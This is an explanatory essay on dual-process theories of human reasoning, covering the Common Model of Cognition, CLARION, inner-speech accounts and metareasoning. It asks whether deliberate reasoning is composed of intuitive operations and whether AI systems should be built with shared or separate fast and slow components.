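# Does deliberate reasoning emerge from intuitive processes or need a separate system? The evidence and what it means for AI design

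## What the question is and the terms it needs

Psychologists have long distinguished two ways in which people arrive at answers. Most adults who read "2 + 2" know the answer without deciding to look for it, but they have to work out "17 × 24". *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from psychologist Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, describes how a reader sees at once that this is a multiplication problem and that neither 123 nor 12,609 can be right, but cannot rule out 568 without calculating. To reach the answer, 408, the reader has to recall a procedure from school and keep track of intermediate results. The reader's pupils widen during this effort, and it would be unsafe to attempt the calculation while turning left into dense traffic.

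System 1 is the usual name for quick processing that gives an answer without working through intermediate steps. System 2, or deliberation, reaches an answer through intermediate steps in working memory, a small temporary store whose contents later steps can read and change. An old question about people is whether deliberation consists of System 1 operations in a suitable arrangement or needs a system of its own. Artificial intelligence (AI) products now also answer both with and without intermediate steps, so engineers face the question of which of these two designs to build, whatever is true of people.

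### Where the names came from

The idea is much older than the names. Evans, in *Dual process theories*, finds it in Greek philosophy and in Freud and credits nobody as its originator. In the late twentieth century, researchers on attention, learning and reasoning each developed their own version. Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, put twelve such theories into a table with two columns, which they gave the deliberately bland headings System 1 and System 2. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, date the labels to a 1999 book by Stanovich. Kahneman's book later introduced them to the general public. It warned that the two systems are "fictitious characters", but readers have tended to forget this. Neither system is located in any one part of the brain, and a sentence such as "System 2 calculates products" describes mental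 arithmetic without explaining it.

By then, both Stanovich and Evans had given up the labels. Some writers used "dual systems" for the bold hypothesis that an old, animal-like mind exists alongside a recently evolved human one, while others meant little more than two sorts of processing. The labels also suggested exactly two systems, which most theorists did not want to claim. System 1 in particular had always covered many different things, including emotional reactions, innate modules, implicit learning and rules practised until they became automatic. Evans and Stanovich therefore went back to the older terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing, which leave open how many systems do each kind of work. In a later interview, Social Science Space's *Paper to Advance Debate on Dual-Process Theories Genuinely Advanced Debate* (2024), Evans rejected a single System 2 in favour of several Type 2 systems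 that share only their use of working memory.

Evans and Stanovich still hold that the two types of thinking differ in kind. They write that a true dual-process theory implies distinct cognitive and neurological systems, but they no longer put the number of systems at two.

AI researchers mostly kept the old labels, System 1 and System 2. Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, treat them as "metaphors and short-hands for two broad classes of information processing". They also draw what they call a very loose parallel between System 1 and machine learning, and between System 2 and programs that use logic, search and planning. That parallel would be a bad definition, because a learned network that writes down its intermediate steps and uses them is deliberating in the sense given above, even if it contains no logic program.

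### What makes thinking Type 2

Older accounts described the two kinds of thinking with a dozen or more pairs of contrasting adjectives, and critics easily showed that the pairs do not always go together. The psychologists Kruglanski and Gigerenzer noted that six of the pairs allow 64 combinations, and objected that only two of these should occur if a dual-process theory is right. Evans and Stanovich reply that no theorist they know of predicted that only two would occur. They distinguish the features that define each kind of thinking from those that usually accompany it.

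On their account, Type 2 processing requires working memory and involves "cognitive decoupling", the ability to keep a supposition apart from what one believes, which hypothetical thinking depends on. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, a forum essay, gives an example in which a person imagines knocking an apple out of a tree with a stone without believing that it has fallen. Type 1 processing is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger occurs, and does not require working memory. The other features on the old list (slow, serial, conscious, controlled, abstract) are correlates, which often accompany Type 2 processing but can be absent.

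Effort causes the most confusion among the correlates. Kahneman includes it in his definition of System 2, whereas Evans and Stanovich list "capacity limited" and "controlled" but not "effortful". In *System-1 and System-2 realized within the Common Model of Cognition*, Conway-Smith and West (2023) say that nobody has defined effort well, and they see little evidence that System 2 takes more of it. Speed is also an unreliable sign of which type of thinking someone is using. Stanovich told Social Science Space that people can practise a sound rule until they apply it immediately, so a fast answer may be logical. Type 2 thinking can also be quick and casual.

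These distinctions matter even more for machines. A machine's response time depends on its hardware, and no one knows what would count as effort or consciousness in one. But an engineer can check whether a machine produces intermediate results, stores them and uses them later, so the definition based on steps and working memory is the one to use for machines.

Even the defining features have critics. Conway-Smith and West use the Common Model of Cognition, a description of the mind's components shared by many computer models, in which nearly all quick responses also depend on working memory. If they are right, using working memory does not by itself distinguish deliberation from intuition, but using it to carry intermediate results from one step to the next still does.

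Psychologists have also argued for decades over whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree. De Neys (2021), in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking*, reviewed the debate, found no good evidence that would settle it, and thought that settling it would make no difference to psychology. Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023), in *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, see little reason to keep the distinction. Dewey, in a commentary on De Neys's article, blames the way psychologists have framed the issue, and argues that they should ask whether thought runs on one type of algorithm or two, rather than whether the two types of thinking have sufficiently different properties. Dewey's question is more useful to people building AI systems, since they have to write or train some algorithm.

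### Three claims inside the word "emergent"

Conway-Smith and West conclude that in humans System 2 "is emergent from the dynamic interactions within System-1". "Emergent" can mean at least three things here, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Composition is the claim that System 2 consists of System 1 operations run in sequence. Learned origin is the claim that deliberation arises through learning rather than being built in by a designer. Shared parts is the claim that the same components produce both quick and deliberate answers. An AI has a shared design if one set of learned parameters produces both kinds of answer, and a separate design if different components produce each kind.

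A claim of composition is worth arguing about only if it means that the steps of deliberation are operations which, on other occasions, produce quick answers on their own. Weaker claims about what intuition and deliberation share don't settle whether they come from distinct mechanisms. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued that both follow rules and therefore call for one unified theory. Evans and Stanovich reply that this has no bearing on whether the mechanisms are distinct, because any automatic process that a computer can model follows rules in some sense. The fact that both are made of neurons doesn't settle the question either. The forum essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* defends a claim close to the stronger one. It describes Type 2 reasoning as largely a chain of Type 1 operations, but holds that the memory stores and some of the rules for handling their contents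 serve Type 2 alone.

A hypothetical machine that adds up shopping bills shows that composition can hold when learned origin and shared parts do not. A trained network takes two amounts and immediately gives their sum. For bills of twenty items, an engineer writes a short program that stores a running total, passes the total and the next price to an adder, stores the result and repeats. The adder is a second copy of the network, on its own chip. Composition holds because the machine adds up a twenty-item bill through nineteen quick sums. Learned origin fails because the engineer wrote the loop. The parts are not shared because, if the chip with the original network burns out, the machine loses its quick answers for pairs of amounts but can still add up long bills.

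If the program calls the original network instead of the copy, a fault in that network causes errors in both short sums and long bills. The two tasks therefore share the machine's most important part, though the loop is still the engineer's work. If we then remove the program, give the network a notepad, and train it with a reward for every correct total until it writes down running totals without instructions, learned origin holds as well.

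Composition could still fail in this last machine. The same training might have produced a different routine for long bills, one that tallies digits column by column and never adds two amounts the way the quick sums do. The machine would still have one network, and its deliberation would still be learned, but its slow work would not consist of its quick work. An engineer who saw only correct totals and a single network could not tell which of the two routines the machine used.

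### Some terms from machine learning

A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple units. Each unit combines the numbers it receives and passes on the result. The network's parameters are the numbers that control how the units combine their inputs. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to improve the outputs. In most systems, the parameters then stay fixed while the network is in use, so the intermediate results of a particular problem need to be stored elsewhere.

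A language model is a neural network that learned to predict how a text continues. It writes by predicting one short piece of text, appending it, and predicting the next piece from the longer text. Its chain of thought is the intermediate text it writes before its answer. Every later prediction can draw on that text, so it can act as working memory, but it takes experiments to find out whether the model relies on it.

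In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and the training procedure adjusts it toward those that earn reward. For a language model, the action may be a whole chain of thought, and the reward may depend only on whether the final answer is correct. Nobody then shows the model what good steps look like, so this kind of training is a natural test of whether deliberate reasoning can arise through learning. Distillation trains a fast process to reproduce the results of a slower one. People seem to do something similar when a skill becomes automatic. Booch and colleagues give the example of reading in one's native language.

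Any system that can give both quick and deliberate answers also needs a way to decide when to deliberate and for how long. This decision is called allocation. A router is a component that makes it by sending each problem to one of several models or solvers. Booch and colleagues suggest several conditions that might trigger a switch to System 2: System 1 has found no solution, a mistake would be dangerous, or an outsider will want the decision explained. A system whose fast and slow parts are both excellent can still perform badly if its router sends hard problems to the fast part.

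### The design question and how to judge an answer

Conway-Smith and West argue that human deliberation emerges from System 1, then ask whether an AI should be built the same way. They suggest that separate systems might avoid some shortcomings of the human mind and can be preferable "from a design and tractability perspective", but that such an AI might also be "less flexible and less adaptive than an emergent levels approach". They spend only a few sentences on this at the end of their paper, hedge most of it, report no test of it, and define none of the terms. Their conjecture is still useful because they identify the expected advantages of each design.

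The design advantage is mostly modularity, which is how far engineers can build, test, replace or inspect one part without changing the rest. If a team replaces the fast component and the slow component scores exactly the same on its own tests, that counts in favor of the design, but if retraining the quick answers unintentionally changes the deliberate ones, that counts against it.

A system is tractable if a team can design, train and run it with the time and computation available. A design does well if it reaches a given accuracy with less computation or engineering work than its rival, and badly if its training keeps failing or each answer costs more than users will pay. Comparing the resources two designs use is not very informative unless they are equally accurate, since almost any system can run on few resources if it is allowed enough errors.

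Flexibility is a system's ability to change how much it deliberates within a single problem. In a proof with nine routine steps and one hard one, a flexible system moves quickly through the routine steps, slows down at the hard one and then speeds up again. A system that must keep the mode it chose at the start will either work slowly through every step or rush the hard one and risk getting it wrong.

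Adaptivity is how well a system adjusts its use of deliberation with experience and to new kinds of problem. An adaptive system learns to solve familiar problems in fewer steps without losing accuracy, and takes more steps when it meets an unfamiliar, harder kind. A system adapts poorly if it keeps giving hasty wrong answers to the new kind until an engineer rewrites the rule for allocating deliberation.

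These criteria can conflict. A strict boundary between two components makes each easier to test, but it may also make it harder to pass a half-finished problem from one to the other. Some designs fall between the two extremes, such as the bill-adding machine with its shared adder and hand-written loop, so a result about the extremes may not apply to them.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

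How human minds work does not settle how to build a machine, because evolution produced the human arrangement under limits that engineers may not face. For example, people can handle only one complex task at a time, and Booch and colleagues ask whether that is "a bug or a feature", since a machine could run several lines of deliberation in parallel. Experiments on people can show which parts of the brain quick and deliberate thinking share, and a computer model of the mind can show that a proposed mechanism would work. Both are good sources of ideas for a designer, but they don't measure how much computing hardware a design would need.

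Mathematics can establish what a given kind of network can or cannot compute, with and without intermediate steps. The theorems hold for idealised networks, and a proof that some setting of the parameters would solve a problem does not mean that training will find it. Training experiments can show whether it does. If deliberation appears in a network that nobody programmed to deliberate, then that kind of network can learn to deliberate. This result would not show whether a design with a separate system for deliberation would have done better.

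Working systems with separate fast and slow parts show that the separate design is feasible. Showing that it is better requires building the rival design too and giving both the same data and computation, so these direct comparisons are the strongest evidence on the design question. AI companies' choices are weaker evidence of a design's merits, because a company may merge two models or split one for reasons of price or convenience, but they do show which designs remain workable when millions of people use them. Tests of how well people can inspect a system's reasoning address one part of modularity, and their results depend on whether the steps the system displays are the ones that produced its answer.

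## Arguments from models of the human mind

Conway-Smith and West reached their conclusion about people by working out how quick and deliberate thinking would each work in a single model of the mind, the Common Model of Cognition. They ran no experiments. The reliability of their conclusion therefore depends on what the model contains and how they matched System 1 and System 2 to its components.

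### The Common Model of Cognition

A cognitive architecture is a computer program that models the fixed parts of a mind, such as its memory systems and how it chooses the next action. Researchers add the knowledge required for a particular task and compare the program's behaviour with people's. The best known are ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed from his theory of human memory, and Soar, which began with work by Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom described what these two and a newer architecture, Sigma, have in common. They called it the Standard Model of the Mind, later renamed the Common Model of Cognition.

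The model has five components. Working memory contains the current situation and goals. Perception adds to it, and an action component carries out movements. Declarative memory stores facts and experiences, such as 7 × 4 = 28. Procedural memory stores knowledge of how to act, which Conway-Smith and West treat as a collection of if-then rules called productions. One such rule might be "if the goal is to find the product of two numbers, then look for it in declarative memory." ACT-R has rules of this kind, and the other architectures have more complicated versions of procedural memory.

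The model runs in cycles, which *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) describes. In each cycle, procedural memory selects a single internal action based on the contents of working memory. That action changes working memory, which can trigger a movement, a shift in perception, a retrieval from declarative memory or just the next action. To retrieve a fact, a rule places a cue such as "7 × 4" in the part of working memory reserved for declarative memory, and the matching fact appears there. A cycle takes about 50 milliseconds in people. Many processes run in parallel within and between the components, but behaviour is sequential because each cycle selects only one action.

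According to *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025), the consensus is that complex behaviour such as planning results from a series of cognitive cycles and needs no modules of its own. Anyone who adopts the Common Model has therefore already accepted much of the claim that deliberation is composed of simpler processes.

### Working out 17 × 24

The multiplication Kahneman used to introduce System 2, 17 × 24, illustrates the assumption. The table gives a hypothetical way the model could reach 408, though many people would split the numbers differently. "Quick" marks perception and retrieval attempts, which can answer an easy question by themselves. "Control" marks the steps that organize the work.

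| Step | What happens | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perception puts 17 × 24 into working memory | Quick |
| 2 | A rule sends 17 × 24 to declarative memory as a cue, and the retrieval fails | Quick |
| 3 | A rule splits 17 into 10 and 7, keeps the original problem, and makes 10 × 24 the current subproblem | Control |
| 4 | Retrieval gives 240 | Quick |
| 5 | A rule saves 240 and makes 7 × 24 the current subproblem | Control |
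| 6 | Retrieval of 7 × 24 fails | Quick |
| 7 | A rule splits 24 into 20 and 4, and makes 7 × 20 the current subproblem | Control |
| 8 | Retrieval gives 140 | Quick |
| 9 | A rule saves 140 and moves on to 7 × 4 | Control |
| 10 | Retrieval gives 28 | Quick |
| 11 | A rule sets up 140 + 28 | Control |
| 12 | Retrieval gives 168 | Quick |
| 13 | A rule brings back the saved 240 and sets up 240 + 168 | Control |
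| 14 | Retrieval gives 408 (many people would have to split this sum again) | Quick |
| 15 | No subproblem remains, so a rule starts the spoken answer | Control |

Every number in the answer comes from a quick step. An adult who reads "7 × 4" gets 28 by the same retrieval as in step 10, so these steps meet the strict test for composition. The control steps are harder to classify. Each is a rule that fires on the contents of working memory in one cycle, just as a quick rule does, but splitting 17 into 10 and 7 does not answer a question people ordinarily ask.

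The sequence contains fourteen rule firings, seven that send a cue and seven that arrange the work. At 50 milliseconds each, they would take 0.7 seconds. People usually need much longer. In this model, the extra time would have to come from the retrievals, which are slower than rule firings, and from steps the table omits, such as silently repeating 240 to remember it.

### The case that System 2 rests on System 1

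According to Conway-Smith and West, the Common Model can run in two ways. If it has rules made for the task, it runs them one after another without using anything else. Otherwise, it has to retrieve information from declarative memory for more general rules to use. These two ways roughly match System 1 and System 2. Conway-Smith and West associate System 1 chiefly with the rules, because rules fire quickly and without a second check, can encode rules of thumb, and become more or less likely to fire depending on reward.

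Conway-Smith and West argue that deliberation cannot proceed without the rules, because a fact in declarative memory has no effect until one rule requests it and another acts on it. The rules, however, can often operate on their own. From this one-way dependence, they conclude that the relation is hierarchical, "with System-2 built on top of System-1", and that the two are not separate modules.

The weak point is the match between System 1 and the rules. If every rule firing counts as System 1, then so do the control steps in the table and every step of any deliberation anyone could write for this model. This guarantees the conclusion. A companion paper, *Clarifying System 1 & 2 through the Common Model of Cognition*, comes close to acknowledging this when it says that System 2 cannot operate separately "due to the architectural constraints of the Common Model". The argument does show that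 if the Common Model is right about people, human deliberation has no separate mechanism. That result is useful, but it is weaker than the claim that deliberation consists only of operations that also serve as quick answers.

Conway-Smith and West support the conclusion with three further claims, about working memory, effort and emotion. In this model, quick responses depend on working memory because a rule fires only when its conditions match the contents of working memory. Responses that perception triggers directly are a partial exception. Conway-Smith and West also see little reason why System 1 should use less working memory than System 2, since the amount used depends on the task's length and intensity.

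Conway-Smith and West illustrate effort with a tired graduate student trying to stay awake at a conference. The setting may make the student nervous, and the student may notice the fatigue and fight it without putting anything into words. Or the student may repeat the instruction "try to focus". Both take effort, but only the second uses explicit concepts and so resembles System 2. If effort is the number of cycles, then 17 × 24 is more effortful than 7 × 4 because it goes on longer. But Conway-Smith and West also suggest that people may find it effortful to take information from one item in working memory, change it and insert it into another. This fairly describes the control steps in the table. If they are right, effort does track a real feature of deliberation, which fits poorly with their view that the two systems lie on a spectrum.

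Emotion, the third topic, traditionally belongs to System 1, but Conway-Smith and West argue that someone reasoning toward a goal has to want to reach it. They report some agreement at a 2022 workshop that emotion runs in parallel with other processes, reads from and writes to working memory, and adjusts settings elsewhere in the model, for example by lowering the threshold for a response. Emotion could therefore bias a calculation at several points.

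These three claims bear less on the number of mechanisms than they may appear to. *The Unity of Higher Cognition* (Sorensen, 2016) follows the philosopher Richard Samuels in distinguishing the idea that the properties of thinking fall into two clusters from the idea that two distinct mechanisms explain those clusters. Dual-process theorists usually assert both. Evidence that quick thinking uses working memory, or that deliberation involves emotion, counts against tidy clusters, but it doesn't settle how many mechanisms there are, since two distinct mechanisms could share these properties.

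The main evidence for the Common Model is that several research groups arrived at similar designs. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord question the standard of evidence behind this convergence. Their doubt seems reasonable, because ACT-R, Soar and Sigma come from a small community whose members read and borrow from one another. Their similarity is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the groups had worked independently. Conway-Smith and West also cite brain-imaging tests in the model's favour.

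### How practice turns instructions into rules

In the Common Model, deliberate skills become quick through a learning mechanism called compilation. A child learning to multiply by ten may first memorise the instruction "write the number and add a zero" as a fact in declarative memory. To multiply 24 by 10, the child needs one rule to retrieve the instruction and another to carry it out. After enough repetition, compilation produces a single new rule. In ACT-R, it does this by merging two rules that fired one after the other and writing the retrieved fact into the result. The new rule is "if the goal is to multiply a number by ten, then add a zero", so the child no longer has to recall the instruction. In many adults, step 4 in the table may well use a compiled rule like this instead of a retrieved fact.

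Soar achieves a similar result by a different method. When it cannot select an action, it creates a substate, a separate part of working memory in which it can work on the problem. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a one-armed robot that puts leftovers into a refrigerator one at a time, opening and closing the door for each. When its instructor tells it to do better, the robot recalls a trace of what it did and finds that it kept closing the door only to open it again. It then imagines having just put one item away with more waiting, and blocks the action of closing the door in that imagined situation. Its learning mechanism turns the result into a rule, so next time it leaves the door open without any analysis.

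Through compilation, quick thinking comes partly from earlier deliberate thinking. This fits an example that Sorensen takes from Samuels: people judge the size of familiar Arabic numerals in about 200 milliseconds, apparently automatically, although these numerals are far too recent for evolution to have supplied the skill. The quick steps that an adult combines to work out 17 × 24 were also first learned in the classroom. So "System 2 is built from System 1" is true of the adult's calculation, but over a lifetime deliberate thinking also builds the quick steps.

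Control can become quick in the same way. Conway-Smith and West note that a person who repeatedly follows an explicit instruction about their own thinking, such as the tired student's, can end up with a rule that works without the words. They think people probably learn the rules for logical thinking this way too, although some may be innate. If so, the model supports a version of learned origin in which evolution provides the cycle and the memories, while instruction and practice provide most of the routines that make a calculation deliberate. Laird and Shiwali Mohan, whose account they use, distinguish automatic learning mechanisms from strategies, such as studying and deliberate practice, that give those mechanisms something to learn from. Deliberation therefore has some influence over what later becomes automatic.

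### Inner speech and the whole person

Some philosophers reached similar conclusions without a computer model. In *System 2 reasoning (and a word about mindwandering)*, Peter Carruthers describes a woman, Jane, taking a standard test of reasoning, the Wason selection task. Four cards show P, not-P, Q and not-Q, and the rest of the information is on their hidden sides. Jane has to say which cards to turn over to check the rule "if P then Q". Like most people, she first thinks of the P card alone. But she has a habit of reflecting, so she pauses, and a sentence comes to her in inner speech, "Hang on, I took a course in logic, what were we told?" Hearing her own question prompts another search of memory. It may bring up a picture of a truth table, or a line from the course about looking for a case where the first part is true and the second false. She now sees that she needs the P and not-Q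 cards.

Each stage of Jane's reasoning uses processes that quick thinking also uses: memory search, imagery, speech, and an attention system that selects what enters working memory. Carruthers argues that reasoning does not require a further mental space in which abstract thoughts, with no sensory form, become conscious. He adds that nothing guarantees a correct result. Jane succeeds because she once learned a valid method and happened to recall it. Someone else might recall a superstition, or a procedure such as consulting a chicken's entrails.

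The account is least detailed about the last step. To get from "look for a case where the second part is false" to the not-Q card, Jane has to match the words of a general principle to the cards on the table, the part of the task most people get wrong. Carruthers says only that the memory would enable her to see the answer. The match may be quick for someone who has had the course. But if it takes several steps, an account of System 2 as quick operations has to include something that arranges them, like the control rules in the arithmetic example.

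*Getting to the heart of the dual-systems distinction* (Frankish, 2013) builds on Carruthers's work and makes agency the main difference between the two types of process. Frankish proposes that Type 2 processes are intentional actions of a whole person, like singing, while Type 1 processes go on in parts of the person, like the heart pumping blood. In his account, people deliberate by stimulating themselves with mental images, mostly of speech. Silently rehearsing a question may prompt an answer from Type 1 processes, and a silent instruction may prompt a decision. One image leads to the next, and the person's beliefs about how one should reason guide the sequence.

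This explains several features usually associated with deliberation. It is slow because it takes many cycles of Type 1 activity, serial because a person can rehearse only one action at a time, and usually conscious because the mental images it uses are. Frankish concludes that System 2 is at most a virtual system, like a computer simulated by a program on another computer, with no separate hardware of its own. If his proposal is right, the brain areas that control speech should be heavily involved in deliberate thought, which researchers can test.

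Frankish says that cycles of Type 1 processing "partially" realise deliberation, which also includes the person's intention to work something out and their standards for doing it properly. His criterion of intentional action is difficult to apply to machines, because it is unclear what would count as an intentional action of a whole language model. His mechanism of self-stimulation is easier to apply, since a language model that writes text and then responds to it is also stimulating itself.

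*System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, by Kaj Sotala, tries to generalise from arithmetic. Sotala thinks 10 × 24 = 240 comes mostly automatically, like 2 + 2, so anyone who uses it to work out 17 × 24 is chaining Type 1 operations through working memory. To check that he had not picked a convenient example, he split each of the first ten activities that Kahneman lists under System 2 into parts. He divides counting the letter "a" on a page into keeping attention on the letters, recognising each "a" (Type 1), and adding one to a count in working memory. He divides walking faster than usual into repeatedly comparing one's present speed with the desired speed (Type 1) and sending corrections to the system that controls walking.

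The exercise makes composition plausible for a much wider range of activities, but its evidence is introspective. Sotala says that the multiplication "feels like" a Type 1 operation, and he admits he is unsure what happens when someone searches memory to identify a surprising sound. His decompositions also do not reduce everything to Type 1 operations, because they repeatedly need rules that direct attention or call for a comparison, which he labels Type 2.

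He quotes a passage from Evans that complicates the search for whatever is left over. Evans thinks of Type 2 systems as "ad hoc committees" that form for one problem and then disband. Different reasoning tasks use different brain regions, and some rapid, preconscious process has to assemble each committee. On this view, System 2 has no fixed set of components, and System 1 determines which ones are used for each problem.

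### The case for distinct parts

In his 1996 paper *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning*, the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman argued that people reason with two systems, one that works by association and similarity and another that works by rules. His main evidence was that people can feel drawn to two contradictory answers at the same time. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Kahneman, readers learn that Linda is a former student activist and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The second cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Many people who understand this still feel drawn to the wrong answer. Sloman reasoned that if one system had produced both answers, the correct one should have replaced the other.

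Sloman compared such cases to optical illusions, in which two lines of equal length still look unequal after an observer has measured them. The observer has two conflicting verdicts, but reached the correct one by reading a ruler with the same eyes. Similarly, in the Common Model, a description of Linda could leave one answer strongly active in memory while a chain of rules leads to another. Sloman's evidence shows that deliberation can reach a result without erasing the quick one, but it doesn't show which processes made up the deliberation.

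Stanovich argues from differences between people, and divides the deliberate mind into two parts. The algorithmic mind supplies the capacity to hold a supposition in mind and compute with it, which intelligence tests measure fairly well. The reflective mind contains a person's goals and habits of thought, including the tendency to stop and question a first answer. A person can be strong in one and weak in the other, for example by having the capacity to solve a problem but rarely stopping to think. People also differ in what Stanovich calls mindware, which is knowledge of how to reason well and learned procedures such as the times tables.

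Carruthers accepts all three factors but argues that none of them requires separate machinery for reasoning. He takes capacity to be the limit of an ordinary, sensory working memory, reflectiveness to be a personality trait, and mindware to be learned. His conclusion seems right. Yet *The dual-process turn* (2016), a critique of recent dual-process theories, still classes him as a two-system theorist, with an intuitive system and a reflective one. A theorist can think that reflection consists largely of quick operations and is still organised enough to deserve its own name.

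Ron Sun's cognitive architecture CLARION has separate levels for deliberate and intuitive processing. The upper level contains explicit rules that a person could state, and the lower level contains neural networks whose knowledge nobody could put into words. Both levels can recommend an action, and the program combines their recommendations. The lower level learns by trial and error. When one of its actions succeeds, the program writes a corresponding rule on the upper level, then widens the rule if it keeps working and narrows it if it fails.

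CLARION's two levels can explain how people become good at something before they can say what they are doing. In one kind of experiment, people learn to control the output of a simulated factory well but give poor accounts of how it works. In *The Interaction of the Explicit and the Implicit in Skill Learning* (2005), Sun, Paul Slusarz and Chris Terry used CLARION to simulate human results on tasks like this. The model could also reproduce a benefit from using explicit and implicit knowledge together. Compilation explains the opposite order, in which a person starts with stated instructions and ends with a skill that is hard to describe.

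A system built on the Common Model can also have skills it cannot report, because it can learn rules through reward without instruction and cannot inspect its procedural knowledge. To put these skills into words, it would have to infer them from its own behaviour. Laird and colleagues describe an agent that does this by recalling its actions from episodic memory, a record of past experiences, and analysing them as the refrigerator robot does. CLARION's account is more direct. But both models divide knowledge into two kinds, so evidence that people can have one kind without the other, as when people with amnesia acquire skills but struggle to learn facts, does not favour CLARION much.

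CLARION's division also differs from the one between quick and deliberate thinking. An explicit rule on its upper level can recommend an action in one step, which is a quick response by the definitions used for System 1 and System 2. Extended problem solving may draw on both levels throughout. Sun's results are therefore good evidence for separating explicit from implicit knowledge, but only indirect evidence that step-by-step reasoning needs a separate system.

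### What belongs to deliberation alone

A process can consist largely of quick operations and still include something else. In the worked multiplication, the working memory that holds 240 while other sums go on may be one such addition, and the rules for what to store and what to do next may be another. Sotala attributes both only to Type 2 processing, and adds that they could do nothing without Type 1 processes to fill working memory. But relying on Type 1 processes for material doesn't make them part of Type 1 processing.

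A defender of Conway-Smith and West can reply that System 1 also uses both candidates. The reply holds for working memory, at least within their model, because quick rules also fire on its contents. For example, a skilled typist who has lost track of the sentence has to stop. Only deliberation carries a result such as 240 from step to step, but that is a different use of working memory rather than a separate part.

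The reply is only partly right about the control rules. They are stored in the same procedural memory as the quick rules and fire by the same mechanism, but a control rule can be needed for some problems and not others. Without the rule that splits a two-digit number, the model still answers 7 × 4 at once but can't do 17 × 24 by this method. Without the fact that 7 × 4 = 28, it fails at both, unless it can get 28 some slower way, such as adding four sevens. So deliberation can use knowledge that quick answers never use, even if it has no mechanism of its own.

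Recent work by the Common Model's designers suggests that it may also need a few extra mechanisms. Laird and colleagues write that the original model dealt with routine and skilled performance, in which working memory contains only the agent's goals and the state of its task. They propose three additions so that an agent can reason about its own thinking: reports in working memory on what each component is doing, including whether a retrieval has failed; a distinct episodic memory; and a way to represent hypothetical situations. An imagined situation has to be similar enough to the real one for the agent's ordinary knowledge to apply, but different enough that the agent doesn't confuse the two. Representing situations in this way is very close to the cognitive decoupling that Evans and Stanovich treat as central to Type 2 thinking.

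Soar and Sigma handle hypothetical situations through substates, which open when procedural memory cannot select an action. In a chess game, once the memorised openings run out, the agent can try possible moves on internal copies of the board and compare the results. It applies its ordinary chess knowledge to those copies, so most of the work draws on the same knowledge as its quick responses. But the substate itself is used when no quick response is available, which makes it the best candidate in these models for a built-in part specific to deliberation. ACT-R has no equivalent. Modellers who want it to plan have to reserve places in its working memory for imagined situations by convention. Since ACT-R can use knowledge to do what Soar and Sigma do with a built-in mechanism, even this part may not need to be built in.

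Laird and colleagues contrast their proposal with architectures that add modules on top of ordinary cognition, and they count CLARION among these. Such modules can monitor the rest of the system while it works and can access representations of the procedural knowledge that drives it. In the unified design that Laird and colleagues propose, an agent can reason only about what reaches working memory, so it cannot search its own rules for a faulty one. They accept this limit because it keeps processing efficient and agrees better with neural models of memory. The agent can also switch rapidly between working on a task and thinking about how it is working, and everything it can learn in one activity is available in the other. Conway-Smith and West expected this flexibility and adaptivity from an emergent design, but Laird and colleagues argue for them from the structure of the model and report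 no measurements.

Conway-Smith and West expected separate systems to be easier to design, but the Common Model's shared machinery is already quite modular because each rule states its own conditions and effects. An engineer can delete the rule for splitting numbers without affecting the times tables. That modularity depends on writing knowledge as distinct rules, so it is lost when the shared machinery is a neural network, in which the same parameters contribute to many skills. SOFAI is an AI architecture with separate fast and slow solvers. Its designers decided against building deliberation out of quick processes, which is how the Common Model produces it.

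## What mathematics says about one mechanism or two

Two areas of mathematics are relevant to the choice between SOFAI's way of producing deliberation and the Common Model's. One concerns how many levels of thinking effort are worth having, given that choosing among them also takes effort. The other concerns what a neural network can compute with and without intermediate steps, and so whether one network can give both quick and deliberate answers.

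### The cost of deciding how much to think

Thinking longer may improve an answer, but it uses time that could go to something else. In the theory of metareasoning, which is reasoning about how to reason, the value of a computation is the improvement a thinker expects from it minus what the thinker loses by spending time on it. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) takes this definition from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. It contrasts a driver avoiding a sudden obstacle, for whom another second of thought could be fatal, with a person choosing a retirement investment, for whom another hour may be well worth it. An ideal thinker would always perform the computation with the highest value and stop when no computation had a positive value.

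Nobody can follow this rule exactly, because the value of one step depends on the steps that come after it. Splitting 17 into 10 and 7 helps only if the thinker then multiplies both parts by 24 and adds the results. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) point out in *Resource-rational analysis* that choosing the best first step therefore requires planning several steps ahead. With ten options at each step, there are a million six-step plans to compare. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves that three simple versions of the task are computationally hard, including dividing limited thinking time among several options.

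Accounting for the resources used in reasoning also leads to a regress. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) starts with an agent that looks for the policy with the highest utility, U. Evaluating policies uses resources, so the agent should maximise U − C instead, where C is the utility lost to evaluation. But searching for the highest U − C also uses resources, which the agent should account for by the same reasoning, and so on. Eventually it has to act on a rule that it has not evaluated.

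The regress ends if the optimising happens in advance. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same hardware would do better in its environment. The designer or a training process does the search for such a program, which then simply runs. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* traces the idea in AI to the mid-1980s. Applying it to people, Lieder and Griffiths think evolution and learning have already found most of the rules of thumb that people use, so nobody has to solve the optimisation problem while making a decision. They add that it is too early to know how close people come to the ideal. In one line of work they review, people's planning achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of decisions and the time they took, although it agreed with the ideal strategy only about 55% of the time.

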